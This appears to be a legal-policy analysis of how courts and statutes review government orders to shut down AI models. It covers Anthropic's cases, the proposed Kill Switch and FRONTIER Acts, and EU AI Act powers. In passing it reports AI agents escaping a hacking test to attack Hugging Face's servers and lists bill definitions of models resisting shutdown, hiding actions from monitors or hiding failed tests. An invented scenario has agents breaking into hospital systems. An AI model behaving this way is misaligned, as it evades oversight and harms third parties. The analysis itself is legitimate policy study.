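On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

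As written, section 4713 looks a lot like the middle position, with written findings, an exception for urgent cases and a designated court. But its 60-day limit is for filing a challenge, not deciding one. Even on a fast schedule, the final ruling came 206 days after the exclusion.

### Laws that keep judges out

Under Section 3252, when the government limits disclosure of its decision, no federal court can review its actions under that section. Endrias and Rozenshtein saw several ways around this bar. It doesn't protect acts that go beyond the statute. Since *Webster v. Doe* (1988), courts have also assumed that Congress leaves constitutional claims open unless it clearly says otherwise. And the bar applies only if there is something secret to protect, but Hegseth had announced his reasons on X. In the end, the government filed its entire record publicly, and Lin decided the case.

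ECRA's bar would have been harder to avoid in June, because it doesn't depend on secrecy. A challenger could not have argued, as Xiaomi did, that officials had too little evidence. It could have argued, as TikTok did, that the order broke a limit in the statute, but it would have had to meet the very demanding test that FedEx failed. The WeChat users' free speech claim would still have been available, but it is uncertain whether free speech protection covers a model's answers.

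### Customers who aren't named in the order

A plaintiff in federal court needs *standing*, which means showing a concrete injury that the disputed act caused and that a ruling could repair. The company named in an order almost always has standing, but its customers may have more trouble showing it.

The WeChat users had standing because the ban would have cut off their own conversations. In October 2020, a judge in Pennsylvania also granted an injunction to three people who made videos for TikTok. He had refused them a month earlier, when only the ban on new downloads was imminent, because that ban would not yet have stopped them from posting. So a user can have the right to sue and still be refused interim relief because the harm isn't serious enough yet.

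Legion, the legal software company that challenged the June order, had lost a product it depended on. The government could have argued that Anthropic caused the loss, since Lutnick restricted only foreign nationals and Anthropic chose to switch the models off for everyone. A similar argument defeated the social media users in *Murthy*. The argument would have been weaker here, because Legion's Canadian developers were among the people Lutnick had barred, and a shutdown was the predictable result of his letter.

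Section 4713 gives customers less access to the courts. It allows a "party notified" of an exclusion to petition the D.C. Circuit and bars all other review. A software firm that had built a military product on Claude but received no notice would apparently be unable to challenge the exclusion in court.

### When deference matters most

Deference to the government on national security, as in *Holder*, can decide a request for interim relief, because the judge has little evidence at that stage and must compare the harm to each side. In April, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the D.C. Circuit found the legal questions, including what counts as urgent, "novel and difficult", but left Anthropic's exclusion in force for the months it needed to answer them.

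Deference has limits. In a brief filed by the law firm Gibson Dunn, 149 former judges told the court that there is no "national security" exception to judicial review (Gibson Dunn, 2026). Beeler and Contreras both ruled against the government because its evidence about the particular company was thin. But neither case involved a shooting war. If a government shut down a model during a cyberattack, courts would probably handle the case as the court in Washington handled Anthropic's, at least for the first few weeks.

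### An order that lasts 18 days

If Anthropic had sued over the June letter on 15 June and the court had ruled in 17 days, as Lin did in March, the ruling would have come on 2 July, two days after Lutnick withdrew the order. With the same seven-day delay, it would have taken effect on 9 July. Legion sued on 23 June, so even a ruling in nine days, as in the TikTok case, would have come on 2 July.

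A judge can act faster than that. Lawyers challenging the 2017 travel ban got a temporary order in a day. But those judges could see at once who was being harmed and how. A judge in June would have had to deal with a technical dispute about a jailbreak, under a statute that rules out most ordinary arguments.

After the order ended, the government could have asked the court to dismiss the case as moot, but it might not have succeeded. A defendant who voluntarily stops the disputed conduct must show that it is "absolutely clear" the conduct won't return, a test that Lin applied in August. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken an American citizen off its no-fly list and promised not to put him back based on what it then knew. The Supreme Court unanimously let his case continue, because the promise did not rule out listing him again for doing the same things. Lutnick went further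 and expressly reserved the right to reimpose his controls. Courts also make an exception to mootness for short-lived acts that are likely to recur, which helped Samuel Sloan in the share-trading case.

These exceptions keep a case alive but don't make it any quicker, and Legion gave up once it had its models back.

### Why a company may prefer to negotiate

Anthropic went to court ten days after Hegseth's post in February but never sued over the June letter. Fear of litigation alone can't explain this, because its case against the Pentagon was still pending when the letter arrived. Hegseth had called his decision "final", and Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. In June, by contrast, the company was already in talks with officials and had a much weaker legal case.

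A company can lose less money by negotiating than by suing. In the earlier invented example, a two-week shutdown costs $400 million. At that rate, a company that gets its model back in 18 days by negotiating loses about $514 million. If it waits 34 days for an injunction, as Anthropic did in the spring, it loses about $971 million, and it might not win. Even winning may not help much. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, its unclassified evidence before labelling it a military company, but the court left the label in place while officials corrected the procedure.

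A company can sue and negotiate at the same time. TikTok was discussing a sale in 2020 while its lawyers were in court. In April, while both its cases were pending, Anthropic said its focus "remains on working productively with the government" (quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). A court ruling can also improve the terms of a deal. The Pentagon agreed to drop Xiaomi's designation two months after Contreras suspended it.

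A right to review can therefore be valuable even if nobody uses it, as long as officials expect a judge to rule soon and look at the evidence. If a ruling had been likely within a week, Lutnick would have had to offer terms that Anthropic preferred to waiting a week. With a ruling at least two or three weeks away under a very strict test, he could ask for much more. The company also negotiates mainly for itself, and its customers take no part in the talks. A private settlement also leaves the next developer with no ruling to rely on.

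### Making review faster and harder to avoid

The most useful change would be a fixed deadline for a first ruling. If courts had to rule on interim relief within five days of a request, as aviation judges do in emergency cases, Legion could have had a decision by 28 June, two days before the withdrawal. Anthropic could have had one by 20 June if it had sued on 15 June. The deadline would have made little difference in the WeChat and TikTok cases, where judges already ruled in time.

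A quick ruling can miss important evidence. On 14 March, five days after Anthropic sued, the government had not filed any evidence. On 17 March an official told Lin that the company might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he no longer made that claim. A judge ruling on the 14th would have missed this change, which helped to show how weak the government's case was. A short deadline therefore works only if the law also specifies who loses when evidence is missing. For an order already in force, it should be the government, because it should have had evidence before it acted.

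Designating one court would prevent contradictory rulings like those of August and September. It would also let a few judges build technical knowledge and get security clearances for their staff. But the choice of court can affect the result. If Anthropic had been able to sue only in the D.C. Circuit, it would probably have had no interim relief last spring. An appeals court is also poorly suited to hearing witnesses about what a model can do. A trial court with a few designated judges, followed by a quick appeal, would suit these disputes better.

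Congress could also state that customers may challenge an order that cuts off a service they pay for, whether or not the order names them. This would have made no difference to the WeChat users, but Legion would not have had to argue about causation, and military software firms would have had a way to contest the section 4713 exclusion. The court could combine the cases to avoid hundreds of separate lawsuits. The Constitution would still require each challenger to have suffered a real injury.

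Letting a case continue after the government withdraws its order is harder, because Congress can't tell federal courts to decide disputes that are over. But Congress can give the challenger a claim that outlasts the order. In *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), a student sued a public college that had stopped him from speaking about his religion on campus, and the college then dropped its policy. The Supreme Court held that his claim for nominal damages, which might be a single dollar, kept the case alive. The US government can't be sued for money without its consent, so Congress would have to authorize even a one-dollar claim. It might also need to cover successful challengers' legal costs. Legion, for example, had little reason to keep paying lawyers for a ruling that would mostly help other people.

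Full damages would go further, by giving a company a reason to continue its lawsuit after the government withdraws an order, and officials a reason to check their evidence before issuing one. The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't let a judge award money, so Anthropic can't use it to recover revenue lost between February and April, and Xiaomi got nothing for the fall in its share price. The only money involved in Lin's injunction was a $100 bond, which Anthropic had to post in case the injunction turned out to be wrong. But damages could also make the government slower to withdraw a mistaken order if withdrawing it looked like admitting the mistake. A statute could reduce that risk by excluding losses after the day of withdrawal and barring lawyers from using the withdrawal as evidence.

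## One incident under four sets of rules

Two House bills introduced on 23 July 2026 would give courts some of the deadlines they now lack. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, and Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed the FRONTIER Act. The European Union already has a law that lets officials take a model off the market. Applying each set of rules to the same incident shows that they differ most in what happens after the model is off.

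### What the AI Kill Switch Act covers

The U.S. Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would apply to a company that runs an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at ordinary cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others, for example as a hosted service, and have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means one particular system, the act would not cover a new model in its first year on sale, because the model had no revenue the year before. It would not have covered Fable 5 in June. If the phrase means all of a company's large systems together, the act would probably have covered Anthropic. The homeland security secretary could settle the meaning by rule.

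The secretary could issue an order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. A U.S. Congress draft dated 13 July defines four kinds:

- A model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- A model hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
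- A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second kind requires harm. The third might include a coding agent hiding a failed test from a monitoring tool, which is fairly ordinary misbehaviour. The main protection against overreaction is that an order must be proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy.

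But the definition leaves out the danger that David Sacks described in June. A jailbreak is something a person does to a model, and nobody claimed that Fable 5 had resisted a shutdown or pursued a goal of its own. The secretary would probably have had to wait until somebody used the jailbreak to kill 10 people or cause $100 million in damage. People who support the bill because they want officials to act before a catastrophe may not have noticed this gap.

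### Orders, appeals and penalties

Before issuing an order, the secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company must then comply as soon as practicable and preserve the model's weights and activity records. Officials must verify that it complied, inspecting its premises if necessary.

The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the draft bill doesn't require it to wait for an answer before going to the D.C. Circuit, so a well-prepared company could file there on the first day. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule and no standard for how closely the judges should examine the order. Only the company that received the order may petition, which would exclude a customer such as Legion.

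The bill requires neither an expiry date nor publication, and it sets no deadline for the secretary's report to Congress. Nonpublic information that companies submit is also exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders would struggle to get the company's account from the department.

Roll Call also reported that a company could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order and up to $2 million a day for failing to build the required controls. The larger penalty may be too small. In the earlier invented example, a two-week shutdown cost a developer $400 million, or about $29 million a day, so disobeying the order would be cheaper than complying. Officials also have to give the company notice and a hearing before they impose a penalty, though they could ask the attorney general to seek a court order in the meantime.

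The bill leaves the government's existing powers in place. If the secretary of homeland security could not find a covered incident, the commerce secretary could still send an "is informed" letter.

### Whether a test counts as an incident

The Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* links the bill to OpenAI's disclosure that its models had hacked another company. But the draft is dated three days before Hugging Face announced the attack and eight days before OpenAI publicly took responsibility, so the attack probably influenced when the sponsors introduced the bill more than how they wrote it.

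The bill might not cover that attack. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, and OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left before they ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. That seems the better reading, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the test was still under way.

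All eight of the summer's disclosed incidents happened during tests, so this is a serious gap. Congress could close it by excluding only what happens inside the test environment.

### The European Union's powers over models

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, supervises general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The EU has recently amended parts of the Act, but the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, marks no change to this power. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

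The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of one of the most powerful models offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter. Anthropic made its promises in June without any such statutory procedure.

*Article 94* of the Act gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which covers, for example, recalls of unsafe goods. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces a recital that describes these rights as a safeguard for providers facing a restriction, withdrawal or recall. Officials must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how it can appeal. They must normally give the company at least 10 working days to comment first. In an urgent case they can act immediately, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and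 promptly review the measure. This review is internal, so the Commission would be checking its own decision.

The Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), give it a second emergency power. They entered into force on 10 August, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Before opening formal proceedings, the Commission can order *interim measures*, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a *prima facie* finding (one based on how the evidence looks at first sight) that the provider broke the Act. The provision sets no time limit on the measures.

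A provider might challenge this power itself. *Article 101* requires the Commission to write "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that can lead to a fine. A power to remove a model before any proceedings begin looks like more than an arrangement or a safeguard. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it seek a restriction, and that the new rule only sets out how to do so quickly.

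A company facing a fine has more protection. It gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, up from 14 in the March draft described in PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the Commission's evidence without redactions. But nobody gets access to the file until the Commission issues its preliminary findings, which may be long after an interim shutdown.

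A provider has about two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a measure. The measure stays in force during the case unless the court's president suspends it. RT France asked for a suspension in March 2022, and the president refused about three weeks later. The EU's judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, but they can only decide whether a restriction was lawful.

### The first European investigations

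The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites Euronews in describing the Office's first steps against OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's attacks. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. By mid-October the press was calling these requests the first test of the Act's limits.

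*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson would say only that officials were assessing the two companies' replies. A formal investigation would come five months after the attack, but the Commission had little reason to hurry because both companies had stopped the tests by the end of July.

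EU law also has a gap for testing because the Act exempts research. Lawyers told the press in October that the exemption covers the summer's tests. Bloomberg's sources suggest getting round it by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. That argument may work against a company that already sells powerful models in Europe, since the Act requires it to assess their risks. It looks weaker for a prototype that nobody outside the company has used.

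### The crisis rule for large platforms

The EU has a stricter emergency rule for social networks than for AI models. Article 36 of the Digital Services Act, its 2022 law on online platforms, applies when extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a large part of it. If a board of national regulators recommends it, the Commission can require a very large platform or search engine to check whether its service is contributing to the threat and to take steps against any such contribution.

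The Commission must publish its decision without undue delay. The required steps can last at most three months, and the Commission can extend them by up to three more if the board recommends it. Neither Article 93 of the AI Act nor the provision on interim measures requires publication or sets a time limit.

Article 36 would be a poor way to stop a dangerous model, though. The platform chooses which steps to take, so the Commission can't order a shutdown, and the board has to meet or vote first. The article also covers only very large platforms and search engines, which most AI models aren't. The EU could copy the time limit and the duty to publish into the AI Act without the rest.

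### Saturday, 2 a.m.

At 2 a.m. on a Saturday in Washington (8 a.m. in Brussels), a security company tells American and German officials that AI agents are breaking into hospital billing systems in both countries. By 4 a.m. the US government's testers have traced the agents to a hosted model that an American company sells worldwide. The agents belong to one of that company's customers, which had asked them only to collect unpaid bills.

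The developer closes that customer's account but won't switch off the model, because it blames the incident on one badly written instruction. The testers think other customers' agents will soon behave the same way. Once the developer receives a binding order, it needs an hour to comply. The incident and its timings are invented, but the legal deadlines are real.

With an **"is informed" letter**, the commerce secretary can act without anyone else's agreement and signs at 5 a.m. If the developer can't separate its foreign users from its American ones, the model is off by 6 a.m. If it can, it may keep serving Americans, whose agents could go on attacking German hospitals. An export rule limits who may use a model, but the danger here comes from what the model does. The letter's legal basis is also doubtful because nothing suggests that a foreign military intelligence service is involved, but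 ECRA rules out most ordinary legal challenges.

Under the **Kill Switch Act**, officials need an extra hour to reach the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The homeland security secretary signs the order at 6 a.m., and the model is off by 7 for Americans as well as foreigners. The attack fits the bill's loss-of-control definition because the customer never wanted the agents to break in anywhere. If the customer had secretly told them to, the secretary might have had no power to act, and officials may not know at 4 a.m. whether the customer did.

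The developer has until 6 a.m. on Monday to ask for reconsideration. If it waits until then, the secretary has until 6 a.m. the following Saturday to answer, and can refuse by doing nothing. The developer could instead ask the D.C. Circuit to suspend the order straight away, though that court took 30 days to answer Anthropic's request in the spring.

**The EU's rules.** German officials alert the AI Office, whose staff have to show that the developer has probably broken the AI Act. They would need to point to something like a poor risk assessment, because a dangerous model doesn't necessarily break the law. There seems to be no public example of the Commission using its interim power, so any estimate of how fast it would act is a guess. If one commissioner already has authority to sign, a decision might be ready by 8 p.m. Brussels time, and the model would be off in Europe an hour later,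 13 hours after the first report. If all 27 commissioners have to agree, the decision seems more likely to come on Monday or Tuesday.

Even then, the decision would only take the model off the European market. An American customer's agents could still reach a hospital in Hamburg over the internet. To stop an attack like this one, European officials would depend on the developer or the US government.

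**A court-first rule.** Suppose Congress copied the workplace safety law, which lets a judge halt dangerous work for up to five days without first hearing the employer. Officials reach the duty judge at 4:30 a.m. with a sworn statement from the testers. The judge asks some questions and signs the order at 7, and the model is shut down by 8. A judge applying a stricter test, such as the one in Anthropic's draft bill, might refuse, because an attack on billing systems may not threaten 50 lives or $1 billion in damage.

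| Rules | Time to shutdown | Time to public reasons | Time to an independent decision | Longest possible duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is informed" letter | 4 hours, perhaps only for foreign users | No duty to publish | No deadline (27 to 57 days in earlier US technology cases) | No limit |
| Kill Switch Act | 5 hours | No duty to publish | No deadline (30 days for Anthropic's request in the D.C. Circuit) | No limit |
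| EU interim measures | 13 hours to several days, in the EU only | The provider gets reasons; the interim rule has no duty to publish | No deadline (about 3 weeks for RT France) | No fixed limit |
| Court-first rule | 6 hours, if the judge agrees | Usually the same day, unless the judge seals the papers | Before the shutdown | 5 days without hearing the developer, then as long as the court orders |

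The three American routes differ by only two hours at the start and by several weeks afterwards, but even the two hours can matter. In the earlier invented example, a dangerous model did either $1 billion or $20 billion of harm over two days. At an even rate, two more hours of attacks cost about $42 million in the first case and $833 million in the second. A mistaken shutdown costs about $29 million a day, so the extra wait for a judge costs as much as a day and a half of mistaken shutdown in the first case and 29 days in the second. That favours asking the judge first if the attack is on billing systems, and acting first, with an independent ruling within days, if it could cripple a power grid. Neither the letter nor the Kill Switch Act would guarantee a ruling that quickly.

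### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed emergency power of the bills in Congress. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. Section 8 of *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike the Kill Switch Act, the bill would cover a developer's internal use of a model, so the secretary could stop an internal test.

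The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office puts the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The Saturday attack would probably not meet it unless the attack spread from billing to patient care. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary, objects that the government would see a lot "but still only act on large events".

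If the attack qualified, the secretary could issue a *provisional order* that Saturday based on a preliminary judgment. The secretary would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why the danger was too urgent to allow this. The order would have to describe the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them.

A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, and the secretary can't issue another on substantially the same facts, which is close to the rule in *Sloan*. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the government has to prove its case and show the developer all the information it relied on. The bill makes no exception to this disclosure rule for classified evidence, so officials might leave such evidence out of their case. The secretary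 can choose who runs the hearing, which makes it less independent than the hearing a pilot gets under aviation law.

After that, the secretary can issue a *final order* for 90 days and renew it as often as necessary, with a new written finding each time. The government must publish final orders and renewals, with redactions if needed. But the bill sets no deadline for publishing them and doesn't require publication of provisional orders. A developer that asks for a hearing may delay publication, because the secretary can't issue a final order until the hearing is decided. The public might therefore wait more than a month to learn the government's reasons.

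The bigger weakness is that courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except to hear claims that the law itself, or the secretary's position under it, is unconstitutional. This exception doesn't clearly cover a claim like Anthropic's against the Pentagon, that officials used a valid law to punish the company for its speech, though judges might insist on hearing one anyway. The sponsors' summary mentions review by the federal trial court in Washington but not this restriction.

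If the bill had been law in June and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had used it, Anthropic would have received reasons for the order and a way to end it. The public would have learned why he withdrew it, because the bill requires the government to publish its reasons for lifting an order. But the order lasted 18 days, so no judge would have examined it. Allowing the trial court to suspend a provisional order, and requiring it to rule within a few days, would fix most of this problem.

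The FRONTIER Act would also partly close the route Lutnick took. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except under section 8, and a developer could sue to block any other attempt. But this protection would depend on the reason officials give. A commerce secretary who wrote that a model might reach foreign military intelligence, and never mentioned a catastrophe, could argue that the export rules still applied. Congress could prevent this by applying the restriction to any order that takes a model away from the general public, whatever the order's stated purpose.

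### Other proposals in Congress

The discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, released by Obernolte and Trahan, would not create an emergency power. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) lists its main provisions on catastrophic risk as audits, transparency, incident reports and a stronger federal testing body. Bullock criticises the June order for giving Anthropic "no due process", but the draft would not have stopped the commerce secretary from sending the same letter on the same terms.

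In September three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not published the bill's text, and the report mentions neither an expiry date nor a duty to publish. Unless the final text went further, the power to block a release would not apply to a model already on sale.

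November's SAFE AI Act outline promises emergency authority and due process, but almost any of the designs above would fit those terms, including one that sends appeals to the official who issued the order. The outline's sponsors could settle much of the dispute by naming the reviewer and the deadline.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that members had not reached a consensus and that President Trump still opposed regulation. If a hosted model attacked hospitals this Saturday and its developer refused to stop it, the commerce secretary would probably send another letter.
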